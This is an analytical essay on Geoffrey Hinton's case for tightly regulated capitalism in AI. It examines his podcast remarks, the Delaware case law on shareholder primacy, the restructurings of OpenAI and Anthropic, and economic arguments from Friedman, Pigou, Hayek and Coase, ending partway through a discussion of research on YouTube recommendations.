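# Geoffrey Hinton's case for tightly regulated capitalism in AI

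## Who Geoffrey Hinton is and what he argues

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and it learns by adjusting those strengths. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Mounk records Hinton explaining this with photographs of birds. A new network has random connection strengths, so it can only guess whether a picture shows a bird. Someone could nudge one connection, run a few hundred pictures through the network, keep the change if the guesses improve, and move on to the next connection. With a billion connections, Hinton says, that would take billions of years. Backpropagation, the method he helped establish in the 1980s, calculates for all the connections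 at once whether each should get stronger or weaker.

Most researchers at the time preferred to build AI from logic and explicit rules, and neural networks stayed on the margins for decades. That changed in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that Hinton built with his students Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky and that broke previous records in image recognition. Google then bought the company the three had formed, according to the profile in the National Academies' *New Heroes* (2026). Hinton guided AI research at Google for a decade and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He resigned on 31 March 2023, aged 75 (Lambert, 2023, *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*), and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

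His best-known warning is that machines may outgrow human control. He also argues that AI companies will do whatever is profitable, so governments should write rules that make the right things profitable.

### The case as Hinton put it in June 2025

Hinton makes his case most fully in the 16 June 2025 episode of *The Diary of a CEO*, entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast. The wording below follows a third-party transcript, The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). The transcript has some obvious mishearings, such as "secret source" for "secret sauce", so its general meaning is more reliable than its exact words.

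Hinton separates two kinds of risk: people may misuse AI for cyberattacks, engineered viruses or the corruption of elections, and AI may become much smarter than people and decide it doesn't need them. He makes his argument about profit when discussing social-media feeds that show people more and more extreme material. He says companies do this because they want profit and will do "whatever it takes" to get more. He adds that the law obliges them to pursue it, a claim that needs checking separately.

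Bartlett suggests that in that case nobody can really blame the companies. Without addressing blame, Hinton replies that capitalism has "done very well for us" and produced plenty of goods, but needs strong regulation. He wants rules under which a company seeking maximum profit has "to do things that are good for people in general". He says regulations are for cases where a company finds it can earn more by harming society.

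Hinton agrees with companies that regulation makes them less efficient, since its whole purpose is to stop them from earning money in harmful ways. He accepts that rules would also bring some disadvantage in competing with China, but asks whether a country wants to compete by doing great harm to its own society. He extends the argument to the larger danger, saying governments must force companies to put resources into safety work because "you don't make profits that way".

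### Externalities, liability and frontier models

Economists call the problem Hinton describes an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction and so does not show in the firm's profit. Smoke from a factory is the textbook case. In a newer example from Bartlett, scammers placed paid adverts on Meta's platforms in which an AI copy of his voice and mannerisms promoted a cryptocurrency scheme. Some of his listeners lost money, though they had no part in the advert sales between the scammers and Meta. Bartlett's team spent weeks asking Meta to remove the adverts, but each time one came down another went up.

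A government can move such a cost back onto the firm by forbidding the conduct, taxing it, or relying on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Liability often depends on showing that the firm was careless. Under strict liability, however, a firm engaged in an especially dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the damage whatever precautions it took. Hendrix (2026), in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*, notes a proposal by Keith Porcaro of Duke Law to apply strict liability to advanced AI.

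A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. Lawmakers use the term to single out the few developers with the most powerful systems. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes such laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, which California, New York and Illinois have passed.

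Hinton's examples include both established products and frontier AI models. The feeds that push people towards extremes have a familiar business model, and regulators can study what they have already done. His fear of losing control concerns frontier models and their successors. Their worst harm has not happened and nobody knows how large it would be, so a rule that works for feeds may be no use for these models.

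### Four premises and a conclusion

Hinton talks his argument through and does not number the steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. AI firms pursue profit.
2. Profit-seeking without guidance sometimes harms society.
3. Rules can change what is profitable.
4. Governments can write and enforce such rules.

Hinton concludes that governments should write rules under which AI firms profit by doing things that are good for people in general.

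Hinton bases his claim that AI firms pursue profit on a legal duty, but a firm that must outspend its rivals to survive will watch its earnings with or without one. His argument could therefore keep this premise even if he were wrong about the law. His later remarks lean toward this view. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he described the companies as focused on short-term profits and not on where AI finally leads.

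Hinton's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Even if profit sometimes does harm and rules can redirect it, a given rule may not be worth having, because rules also have drawbacks, as Hinton grants. He would need to show that the harm prevented outweighs those drawbacks, including the effects of badly drafted rules. He offers no general defence of that claim. He seems to think it obvious for the cases he has in mind, and for some of them it may be. Market-oriented economists tend to object most strongly at this point. Someone can accept everything Hinton says about profit and still doubt that officials will do better, but that is a general argument about regulation rather than a reply to him.

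Taken literally, Hinton's conclusion that rules should leave *only* beneficial ways to earn money would require a regulator to foresee every harmful one. A more modest reading is that government should close off the harmful routes it knows about and leave the rest of the market alone. Hinton's examples fit the modest reading, since he names Google Search as a product that needed no regulation.

Hinton has doubts about whether governments can regulate AI companies well. He tells Bartlett that deciding what harms society is "the job of politicians", but adds that this is not so good if the companies own the politicians. He recalls a US education secretary who called AI "A1" when talking about bringing it into classrooms. He says we now need a world government that works, run by thoughtful people, but "that's not what we got". His premise about governments is therefore more a demand than a belief,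 but his argument needs it because the other three premises describe a problem without offering a remedy.

Some of the dangers Hinton lists also fall partly or wholly outside his argument. A person with a grudge who uses AI to design a virus is not trying to make money, though rules could still bind the firm that supplied the model. Armies that build autonomous weapons are not firms, so better incentives for private companies would not solve that problem. Hinton points out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses, and concludes that governments will regulate companies and people but are "not willing to regulate themselves".

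### Laissez-faire, public ownership and a halt

Laissez-faire is the view that government should leave markets largely alone. Its usual defence goes back to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who seek their own gain end up serving others without meaning to. Hinton accepts much of this. He credits capitalism with real achievements and expects AI to be "magnificent" in health care and education. But he denies that self-interest alone will serve others when a firm can profit from harm, or when the product may end up smarter than its makers.

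Hinton called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership in an interview with the Guardian in May 2023, soon after he left Google. Fortune (2023) repeated the socialist remark. His 2025 case for regulated capitalism does not depend on that objection. He accepts the existence of private, profit-seeking firms and considers what rules should bind them. He does not use "regulated capitalism" to mean nationalisation, and a reader can accept his argument without being a socialist. The two positions are still compatible, since someone who would prefer public ownership may also want strict rules for the private companies that exist.

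Hinton also does not propose halting AI. By May 2023, more than 1,100 technology figures had signed an open letter for a six-month pause, an idea Hinton called "utterly unrealistic", according to another Fortune article of that month. He made a similar point to Bartlett in 2025, saying that AI is too useful in too many fields, that arms-selling countries want it for weapons, and that China would not slow down if the United States did. That November, he and Senator Bernie Sanders urged regulation at Georgetown University while treating AI as inevitable, The Hoya reports. These arguments are mostly predictions about what companies and states will do, and they do not show that a halt would be wrong if it were possible. Hinton has also lately sounded less sure that AI is beneficial. In November 2026 he said that people might turn out to have been better off without it, as Booth (2026) reports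 in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*.

### From "shout fire" to the steering wheel

In 2023 Hinton was warning about AI but had no remedy to propose. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he told a technology conference that spring. He told an audience in Cambridge that he had decided to "shout fire" without knowing which way to run.

In December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance AI would cause human extinction within three decades. He said that "the profit motive of large companies" would not be enough to make them develop it safely, and that only government regulation could force them to do more safety research. According to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, he also worried that "the invisible hand" would not keep people safe. These remarks concern safety research and extinction, a narrower claim than the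 one he made six months later in the Bartlett interview, which covers anything a company might do for money. During 2025 he extended the argument to economics, telling the Financial Times that AI would bring a surge in both unemployment and profits, a forecast that Ma (2026) revisits.

Hinton was using the car comparison by April 2026. Speaking by video link to a conference in Geneva, he said that opponents of regulation were spending heavily to persuade the public that unregulated AI is an accelerator and regulation a brake. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel," he said, in the AFP report carried as Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). With this image he answers the complaint that rules slow progress. He likens regulation to a steering wheel, which controls where the car goes and which even a driver in a hurry needs, rather than to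 a brake, which only trades speed for safety.

It is a good reply, but it leaves out a drawback that Hinton had admitted a year earlier, when he agreed that regulation makes companies less efficient. He also still sees a need for brakes. *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, Okic's article for the UN's news service, reports him saying that a car without a brake is in trouble on a hill and a car without a steering wheel is in "even more trouble". The headline reverses his emphasis by focusing on the brakes. He has since backed approval before release, as for medicines, which would act as a brake on any product that failed.

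Hinton used the steering wheel comparison again in late July 2026, at the National Conference of State Legislatures' yearly meeting in Chicago, according to a paraphrase by Strategies 360, a consultancy that attended. Hendrix describes a packed ballroom, a Republican legislator from Utah sharing the stage with Hinton, and some applause for the defence of regulation. On 16 September he addressed a briefing for US senators led by Sanders, and on 6 October he used the comparison again on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to the Chinese-language summary in Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), he said there that companies may earn a great deal from useful products, and that governments should use regulation, taxes and incentives to align profit with social benefit as far as possible. Taxes and incentives go beyond the means he had named to Bartlett. "As far as possible" also sounds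 softer than "have to", but it is translated from a paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that his position had softened.

All of these are spoken remarks, most of them answers to an interviewer, and they are loosely worded. Hinton's recent signed texts deal with other parts of the problem. On 28 September 2026 he and several co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on whether AI that automates AI research could set off a runaway acceleration. They call their evidence preliminary, according to Huxiu. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. His book with Patchen Barss, *Smarter Than Us*, is due from Viking on 26 January 2027. In its description of Hinton and Barss (2027), the publisher promises a "call to arms" about superintelligence,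 but it is not yet clear whether the book makes the argument about profit more carefully.

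## Whether AI companies are bound to put profit first

Hinton told Bartlett that big companies are "legally required" to try to maximise profits, and he repeated the claim on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*. He is more careful in the extract on CEOInterviews, where he adds "as I understand it" and refers to publicly listed companies. He also complains there that these companies have no matching legal duty to avoid wiping out humanity. Lawyers use the term shareholder primacy for the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. American courts accept a looser version of this view than Hinton describes.

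### What directors owe to shareholders

Each American company comes under the corporate law of one state, which for Meta, OpenAI and many other large firms is Delaware. Directors are fiduciaries, meaning they must act for someone else's benefit. In Delaware they owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them not to put their own interests first.

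A shareholder who thinks the directors have failed can sue, but must first overcome the business judgment rule, which the 2010 Delaware opinion in *eBay v. Newmark* explains. The judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The shareholder can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it. Otherwise the court will leave the decision alone if it can find any rational business purpose behind it.

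Suppose an AI company delays a new model for three months of extra testing and loses some customers to a rival. If a shareholder called that a waste of money, the directors could reply that a disaster would have brought lawsuits and driven away far more customers. A Delaware judge would almost certainly accept that answer without looking further. Hinton's claim is fairly accurate about what directors ought to aim for, but it implies a threat of court enforcement that hardly exists.

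### Ford, craigslist and Hobby Lobby

The best-known statement of shareholder primacy comes from a Michigan lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company. In 1916 the company had almost $54 million in cash and municipal bonds and could expect a yearly profit of more than $60 million. Henry Ford, who controlled it, decided to pay no more special dividends for the time being, which left shareholders with regular dividends of $1.2 million a year. He wanted to build a much bigger plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The price cut meant giving up at least $48 million on 600,000 cars. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued. Ford testified that he hoped to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry as widely as he could.

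In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but they may not replace it with another. The court ordered the company to pay a large dividend but refused to stop Henry Ford's planned expansion, because he could raise prices again at any time and "judges are not business experts". It also saw nothing wrong with incidental humanitarian spending, such as a hospital for employees. The legal scholar Rhee (2023) treats the sentence about profit as a gratuitous remark. Even if that sentence is taken at face value, the ruling left Henry Ford free to carry out most of his plan.

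Delaware's nearest equivalent is the craigslist case. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site and kept most of its listings free. eBay, a minority shareholder, had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that threatens to dilute the holding of anyone who buys more than a set share of the stock. This made eBay's stake hard to sell as a single block. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

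The judge, Chancellor William Chandler, said he admired their wish to serve communities, but he struck the plan down. He ruled that the two men had to promote the company's value for its stockholders because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

Of the three cases, this one gives Hinton the most support, but it still falls well short of imposing a duty to maximize profit. Chandler did not order craigslist to start charging for its free listings. He wrote that courts would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular company culture would eventually benefit stockholders. He added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected. They lost partly because they made no serious attempt to connect their culture to profit, and partly because Delaware courts examine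 a poison pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision.

The third case, *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc* (2014), supports the opposite view. Two families who owned companies objected on religious grounds to a federal rule about insurance cover for contraceptives, and the government argued that for-profit companies could not exercise religion. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that corporate law does not require companies to "pursue profit at the expense of everything else". A company may, for example, spend more on pollution control than the law demands.

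Critics of shareholder primacy often quote that passage, but Alito added the condition "so long as its owners agree". Each company in the case belonged to a single family, and Alito thought it unlikely that the unrelated shareholders of a large listed company would agree to run it on shared religious beliefs. He was also interpreting a federal religious freedom law, and he relied on the state laws of Pennsylvania and Oklahoma. The passage shows that Hinton's claim is too broad if it is meant to cover all companies, but it is less helpful to the directors of a listed company whose investors want returns.

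### Meta in the Delaware court

A more recent case involves Meta, one of the companies Hinton had in mind when he complained about feeds. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most of the company's public shareholders are institutions that invest across the whole economy. If Meta earns more by damaging society, they lose on their other investments what they gain on Meta. He concluded that the directors had a duty to consider that damage.

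McRitchie drew his examples from press reports on leaked company documents. According to his complaint, Meta changed Facebook's algorithm to favour reshared posts, staff warned that this was making the site "an angrier place", and Mark Zuckerberg refused fixes that would have reduced engagement. The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, while in 2021 Meta spent more than $44 billion buying back its shares. No court has tested these allegations in this case, because the judge had to assume they were true when deciding whether the suit could go ahead.

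Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, held that directors owe their duties to a company's stockholders as investors in that company alone. Meta's directors had openly said that they ran the company this way and that Delaware law required it, which is close to what Hinton says about them. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a note by the law firm that defended the directors, describes the duty as maximising the corporation's long-term value.

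Laster did not say that directors must ignore harm to outsiders. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that the law does not require a board to reduce such harm but lets it choose to. Laster also noted that lawmakers can address the harm themselves, and that founders who want different duties can write them into a company's charter.

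Hinton is therefore about half right on Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company must aim at value for its stockholders and cannot openly abandon that aim for the sake of humanity. But they may take a long view of value, have wide freedom in how they pursue it, and may not knowingly break the law to increase it. That freedom matters to the question of blame, which Hinton passed over when Bartlett raised it. If the complaint against Meta is accurate, its executives cannot say the law made them choose the angrier feed.

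### Pressure without a legal duty

Hinton's argument requires only that AI firms do pursue profit, and there are other reasons they might have to. OpenAI is a useful test because for years its directors had nearly the opposite legal duty, and no investor could have sued them for earning too little. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and its charter says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.

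OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which collects OpenAI's own statements, puts those donations at $130.5 million. By 2019 the company had concluded that it would need billions for compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. It set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. OpenAI said in a court filing that some later investors insisted on terms that would let them out of funding commitments, or give them their money back with interest, if the company did not simplify its capital structure. It also told the court that, unlike all its significant competitors, it could not offer ordinary shares to investors and staff.

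Employees can apply pressure too. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hundreds of staff threatened to leave with him, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to put its mission first, but it could have lost most of the company's staff by using it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales reports his colleague Oliver Hart's remark that things might have gone differently in Washington state, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

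Competition also matters, though economists disagree about how much. On the same programme, Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at MIT, called the AI market "a free-for-all" in which good behaviour by OpenAI would not stop anyone else. Zingales thought a few large firms dominated the market, and pointed out that OpenAI would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft if entry were easy. After the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a competitive model, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, Zingales said that Mullainathan had been right about barriers to entry.

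This disagreement matters to Hinton's case because a firm facing unrestrained competition has almost no room to give up profit for safety, while a firm protected from competition has plenty. Henry Ford could plan to give up $48 million because, as Roe (2021) points out, he had a highly profitable monopoly. Meta had similar room in 2021, when it made $39.3 billion in profit. Investors could not have removed Zuckerberg for accepting a little less, since he controlled most of the votes with only 13.6 per cent of the equity.

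The argument from pressure works well for a frontier developer that must keep raising money, but poorly for the social-media feed, Hinton's favourite example. For Meta, he has to rely instead on his view that the owners want short-term profits. He does not say the same of the researchers. In an interview first published in August 2025, he told Rogelberg that they follow their curiosity and rarely start by asking about humanity's future.

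"Short-term" is a doubtful description of firms that commit billions to models long before those models pay for themselves. Their deadlines are more likely to come from the next funding round or a competitor's next release. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton first told Bartlett that money drove Altman's softer statements about AI risk, then corrected himself and said it was some combination of money and power. He added that competition between companies, as well as between countries, was making development go "faster and faster". Rules about profit will do little to restrain someone who mainly wants power, unless that person needs the profit to get it.

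### Friedman and the rules of the game

The Chicago economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of profit-seeking in his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. The essay is about business in general and long predates the debate over AI. Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners. An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. He is in effect collecting a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected him to do either. Friedman thought such decisions belonged to governments, which answer to voters.

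Friedman also doubted that a public-spirited executive would last. Shareholders could dismiss him, and customers and employees could move to less scrupulous competitors. This is close to the argument from pressure, except that Friedman found that pressure reassuring.

In his essay on the social responsibility of business, Milton Friedman argued that a business should increase its profits so long as it "stays within the rules of the game", which he explained as open and free competition without deception or fraud. He also mentioned conforming to the law and to ethical custom.

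By setting that condition, Friedman accepts a good deal of Hinton's argument. Both men think it unwise to rely on executives to restrain themselves for the public's sake, and both leave the political process to set the limits on how firms compete. If a legislature banned feeds that push users towards extremes, Friedman's executive would have to obey the ban and could not fairly call it an attack on capitalism.

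They still disagree about how many rules the game should have. Friedman's short list of rules covers the scam adverts that copied Bartlett's voice, since those are fraud. It does not obviously cover a feed that gives people more and more of what they click on, or a company that releases a powerful model after hurried tests without lying about it. Friedman accepted in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that harm to third parties can justify government action, but he warned that such action has its own drawbacks and was sceptical of most regulation in practice.

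Friedman's argument is weaker where the rules do not yet exist. A firm that causes a new kind of harm is within the rules until a legislature changes them. Friedman considered the complaint that politics is too slow for urgent problems. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically instead. Hinton spends much of his time trying to persuade legislators and the public, which is the method Friedman approved of, but he worries that a machine able to escape human control may not leave time for a second attempt.

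### Shareholders who want more than money

Friedman assumed that shareholders with a social conscience could give their dividends to good causes. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales argued that this works only if the harm can be separated from the business that makes the money. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who care about mass shootings cannot use their dividends to undo one, and it would be far cheaper for Walmart not to sell the magazines. Such shareholders may prefer a lower return from a company that behaves better. Hart and Zingales therefore want managers to find out what shareholders value, for instance by letting them vote on company policy.

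The argument applies to advanced AI even more clearly than to guns. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, investors can't undo the harm by donating their dividends, and human extinction, Hinton's worst fear, would be just as irreversible. An investor who believed a model carried these risks would want the company to hold it back. That would satisfy Alito's condition that the owners agree, and the directors could slow down without betraying them.

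Shareholder voting has limits, though. At Meta's annual meeting in 2022, the board opposed four shareholder proposals on social harms, including one for a report on how pursuing profit might damage the wider economy. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so no proposal could pass without him. Even a fair vote would exclude most of the people at risk, since a teenager harmed by a feed or a worker in a country with few investors has no shares to vote. Hart and Zingales widen the range of goals a company may pursue, but they still leave the choice to shareholders.

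### OpenAI's conversion

The two economists later signed the April 2025 letter Not for Private Gain, as did Hinton. The letter responded to OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a public purpose named in its charter. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have kept shares in the new company but lost control of it.

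The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to demand an explanation for the plan and to stop it. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, with its mission legally above profit and the cap on investors' returns still in place. They also wanted the nonprofit to own any artificial general intelligence the company built. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a statement of his own, which Newsday carried in an Associated Press report, Hinton said he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to carry it out "instead of enriching their investors". In August 2025 he joined a second letter, which asked for more openness about the restructuring, according to Encode (2025).

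The first letter describes the limits of a public benefit corporation. Its directors may balance profit against the public purpose, so they have more freedom than Newmark and Buckmaster had. But if they get the balance wrong, the people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue. Only shareholders can, and most of them have a financial reason to complain about too little profit but not about too much. The old nonprofit's directors, by contrast, had a duty to the public that an attorney general could enforce.

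The signatories got part of what they asked for. Attorney General Kathy Jennings said in the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) that OpenAI had changed its plan after her office and California's intervened. In late October 2025, Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the new public benefit corporation.

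The nonprofit controls the corporation through its power to appoint and remove directors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the nonprofit board's safety committee can also stop the release of a product, and that within a year at least two members of the nonprofit's board must not also sit on the corporation's. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any limit on its powers, according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*.

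The letter's organisers counted 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still calls the result contrary to the charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. The organisers most valued a requirement that the corporation's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding on safety and security, which goes further than the balancing of interests required in an ordinary public benefit corporation.

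Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 might count as an attempt, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's case on balance. The new terms strengthen the board's legal position but don't reduce its need for money and staff.

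### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Investors therefore cannot replace most of the directors simply because a delayed product costs them money, which weakens one of the threats Friedman thought a public-spirited executive would face.

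The protection is incomplete because, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which may make their own interest in profit smaller than usual. But the pledge does not reduce the money the company has to raise for compute.

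The structure lets Anthropic's leaders put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to. Zuckerberg's majority gives him similar freedom at Meta, and if McRitchie's complaint is accurate, he used it to protect engagement. Unlike Meta, Anthropic has a trust, whose value depends on whether the trustees know enough to disagree with the founders and are willing to replace directors when they do. Investors also have some influence without votes. They can decline to buy new shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to pay for compute and keep employees who are paid partly in stock.

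### Whether such structures could replace outside rules

An AI company's directors may see a dangerous test result months before any official does, and they can stop a release without waiting for a new law. On the Chicago programme, Zingales argues that regulation works well for assigning liability but badly for steering where a technology goes. He concludes that the companies' own governance has to provide some of that direction.

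But a company's charter binds only that company. If Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee held back a model, a competitor with an ordinary board could release a similar one, and the cautious company would lose customers without making anyone much safer. Mullainathan's remark about OpenAI applies here even if the market is less competitive than he thought, because one capable rival is enough. A rule that covered every developer in a market would at least keep the cautious ones from losing customers this way.

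Mullainathan also pointed out that even without the profit motive, people would disagree about what is good for society, and a board with a public mission would have to pick an answer on everyone's behalf. He suggested that the public might help choose some directors, or that different companies might reflect different views. Zingales replied that people disagree less about serious harm to humanity, and that Facebook's fault had been to give some harms no weight. He is probably right about catastrophes, but for the many smaller choices about what a chatbot may say or whom it may replace, Anthropic's trustees have no better claim to speak for the public than Friedman's executive had.

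OpenAI's case also suggests that a good corporate structure depends heavily on outside rules. The nonprofit's directors had approved a plan that would have ended its control. Two elected attorneys general got them to change it, using powers over charities that California and Delaware already had. Those powers applied to OpenAI because it began as a charity. They don't cover a developer that began as an ordinary business, so a legislature would have to impose a comparable duty on it.

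## How a rule can make the harmful choice unprofitable

Hinton explains his mechanism to Bartlett by comparing two Google products. Google Search needed no regulation, he says, because it "just made information available to people". YouTube does need it, because it shows people adverts and more and more extreme videos. Google sells advertising on both, so its motive is the same, but Hinton sees a difference in how they affect everyone else.

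In The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton says people love to be indignant, so they click on whatever makes them indignant. YouTube and Facebook choose what to show next by what will get clicks, and clicks sell adverts. Showing people balanced material would bring in fewer clicks and less money. Hinton thinks politicians already understand this problem and "just need to get on and regulate it".

Search is a less clear example than he suggests. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so search needed at least competition law. But that case was about how Google treated its competitors. Hinton means that someone who looks up a bus timetable gets what they wanted and nobody else is worse off.

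### Two designs for a feed

Suppose a company can run its feed in two ways, and assume for simplicity that users enjoy both equally. Design A shows whatever gets the most clicks. It earns $10 million a week and does $8 million of harm to outsiders. Design B mixes in calmer material, earns $7 million and does $1 million of harm.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10 | 7 |
| Harm to outsiders | 8 | 1 |
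| Net gain to society | 2 | 6 |
| Profit after a charge of 1 per unit of harm | 2 | 6 |

Without regulation, the company picks A, because 10 is more than 7 and the harm does not appear in its accounts. Society would do better with B. If the government charges the company an amount *t* for each unit of harm, design A earns 10 − 8*t* and design B earns 7 − *t*. B becomes more profitable when 7*t* is greater than 3, so *t* must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43.

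The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes of this kind in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), along with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. The textbook version sets *t* at 1, so the company pays for all the harm it does. The last two rows of the table then match, and a company that considers only its own profit makes the choice that is best for society, which is the effect Hinton wants rules to have.

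A lower charge can work, but less reliably. At *t* = 0.5, the company in the example still moves to B. But if B earned only 5, the company would stay with A, even though society would still gain more from B.

A ban on A, or a fine of more than 3 for using it, would have the same effect as the tax. The choice of instrument matters more when the regulator has not thought of every design. Suppose design C earns 9 and does 2 of harm, for a net gain of 7. A company that pays for its harm has a reason to look for C, and a ban on A leaves the company free to look for it. A rule that required B would exclude C and leave society worse off by 1 than with C. Hinton's wording, that government should "constrain the big companies", fits any of these rules.

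### What the regulator has to know

The rule can backfire if the regulator overestimates the harm. Suppose A causes harm of only 2, but the regulator estimates it at 8 and charges the company that amount. The company then switches to B. Society gains 6 from B when it would have gained 8 from A, so the rule leaves society worse off by 2.

The regulator does not need to know exactly how much harm A does. With these profits, B is the better design whenever A's harm is above 4. An estimate of 8 therefore leads to the right choice if the actual harm is 5 or 12, but to the wrong one if it is 2. To choose correctly under a ban, the regulator must also know how much profit the company would give up by switching, which the company works out for itself under a charge.

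Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that officials lack such knowledge in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring them together in a way no central office could. He was attacking central planning, but his argument also bears on Hinton's case.

Hayek's point is serious when applied to the feed. Nobody trades in political hostility, so it has no market price, and a regulator cannot measure it as it might measure soot. But the company does not know what the hostility costs either. Leaving the feed alone amounts to setting the charge at zero, which is also a guess. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that factory smoke and noise call for some substitute for the price system, so he did not think ignorance always justifies doing nothing.

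In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase questioned whether the government had to set a charge at all, since the two sides could bargain. In the first example, moving from A to B spares outsiders 7 of harm and costs the company 3 of profit. If the outsiders paid the company 5 to switch, both sides would gain. If A's true harm were only 2, the outsiders would offer at most 1, the company would refuse, and A would rightly stay in place without any official having to estimate anything. If outsiders had a legal right to be free of the harm, the company would have to pay them instead, but it would still choose the same design.

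This works only if bargaining is cheap, and Coase stressed that it usually isn't. He wanted economists to compare real arrangements, including doing nothing, and to count all the costs of each. A feed that divides a country affects tens of millions of people, some of whom never use it. They cannot all negotiate with Google, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Coase thought government regulation was more likely to help when a nuisance affects a large number of people, as smoke does. By his standard, the feed is a fair candidate for regulation if the harm is big enough.

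### Whether YouTube leads people to extremes

The large figure for harm in Hinton's example comes from his claim that YouTube shows people increasingly extreme videos. For some years, most research seemed to support that claim. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) examined 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to extremist and other problematic videos. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two cleared it. *Algorithmic Extremism*, an early audit that disagreed with most of the research, sorted nearly 800 political channels and concluded that the algorithm discouraged viewers from visiting radical ones.

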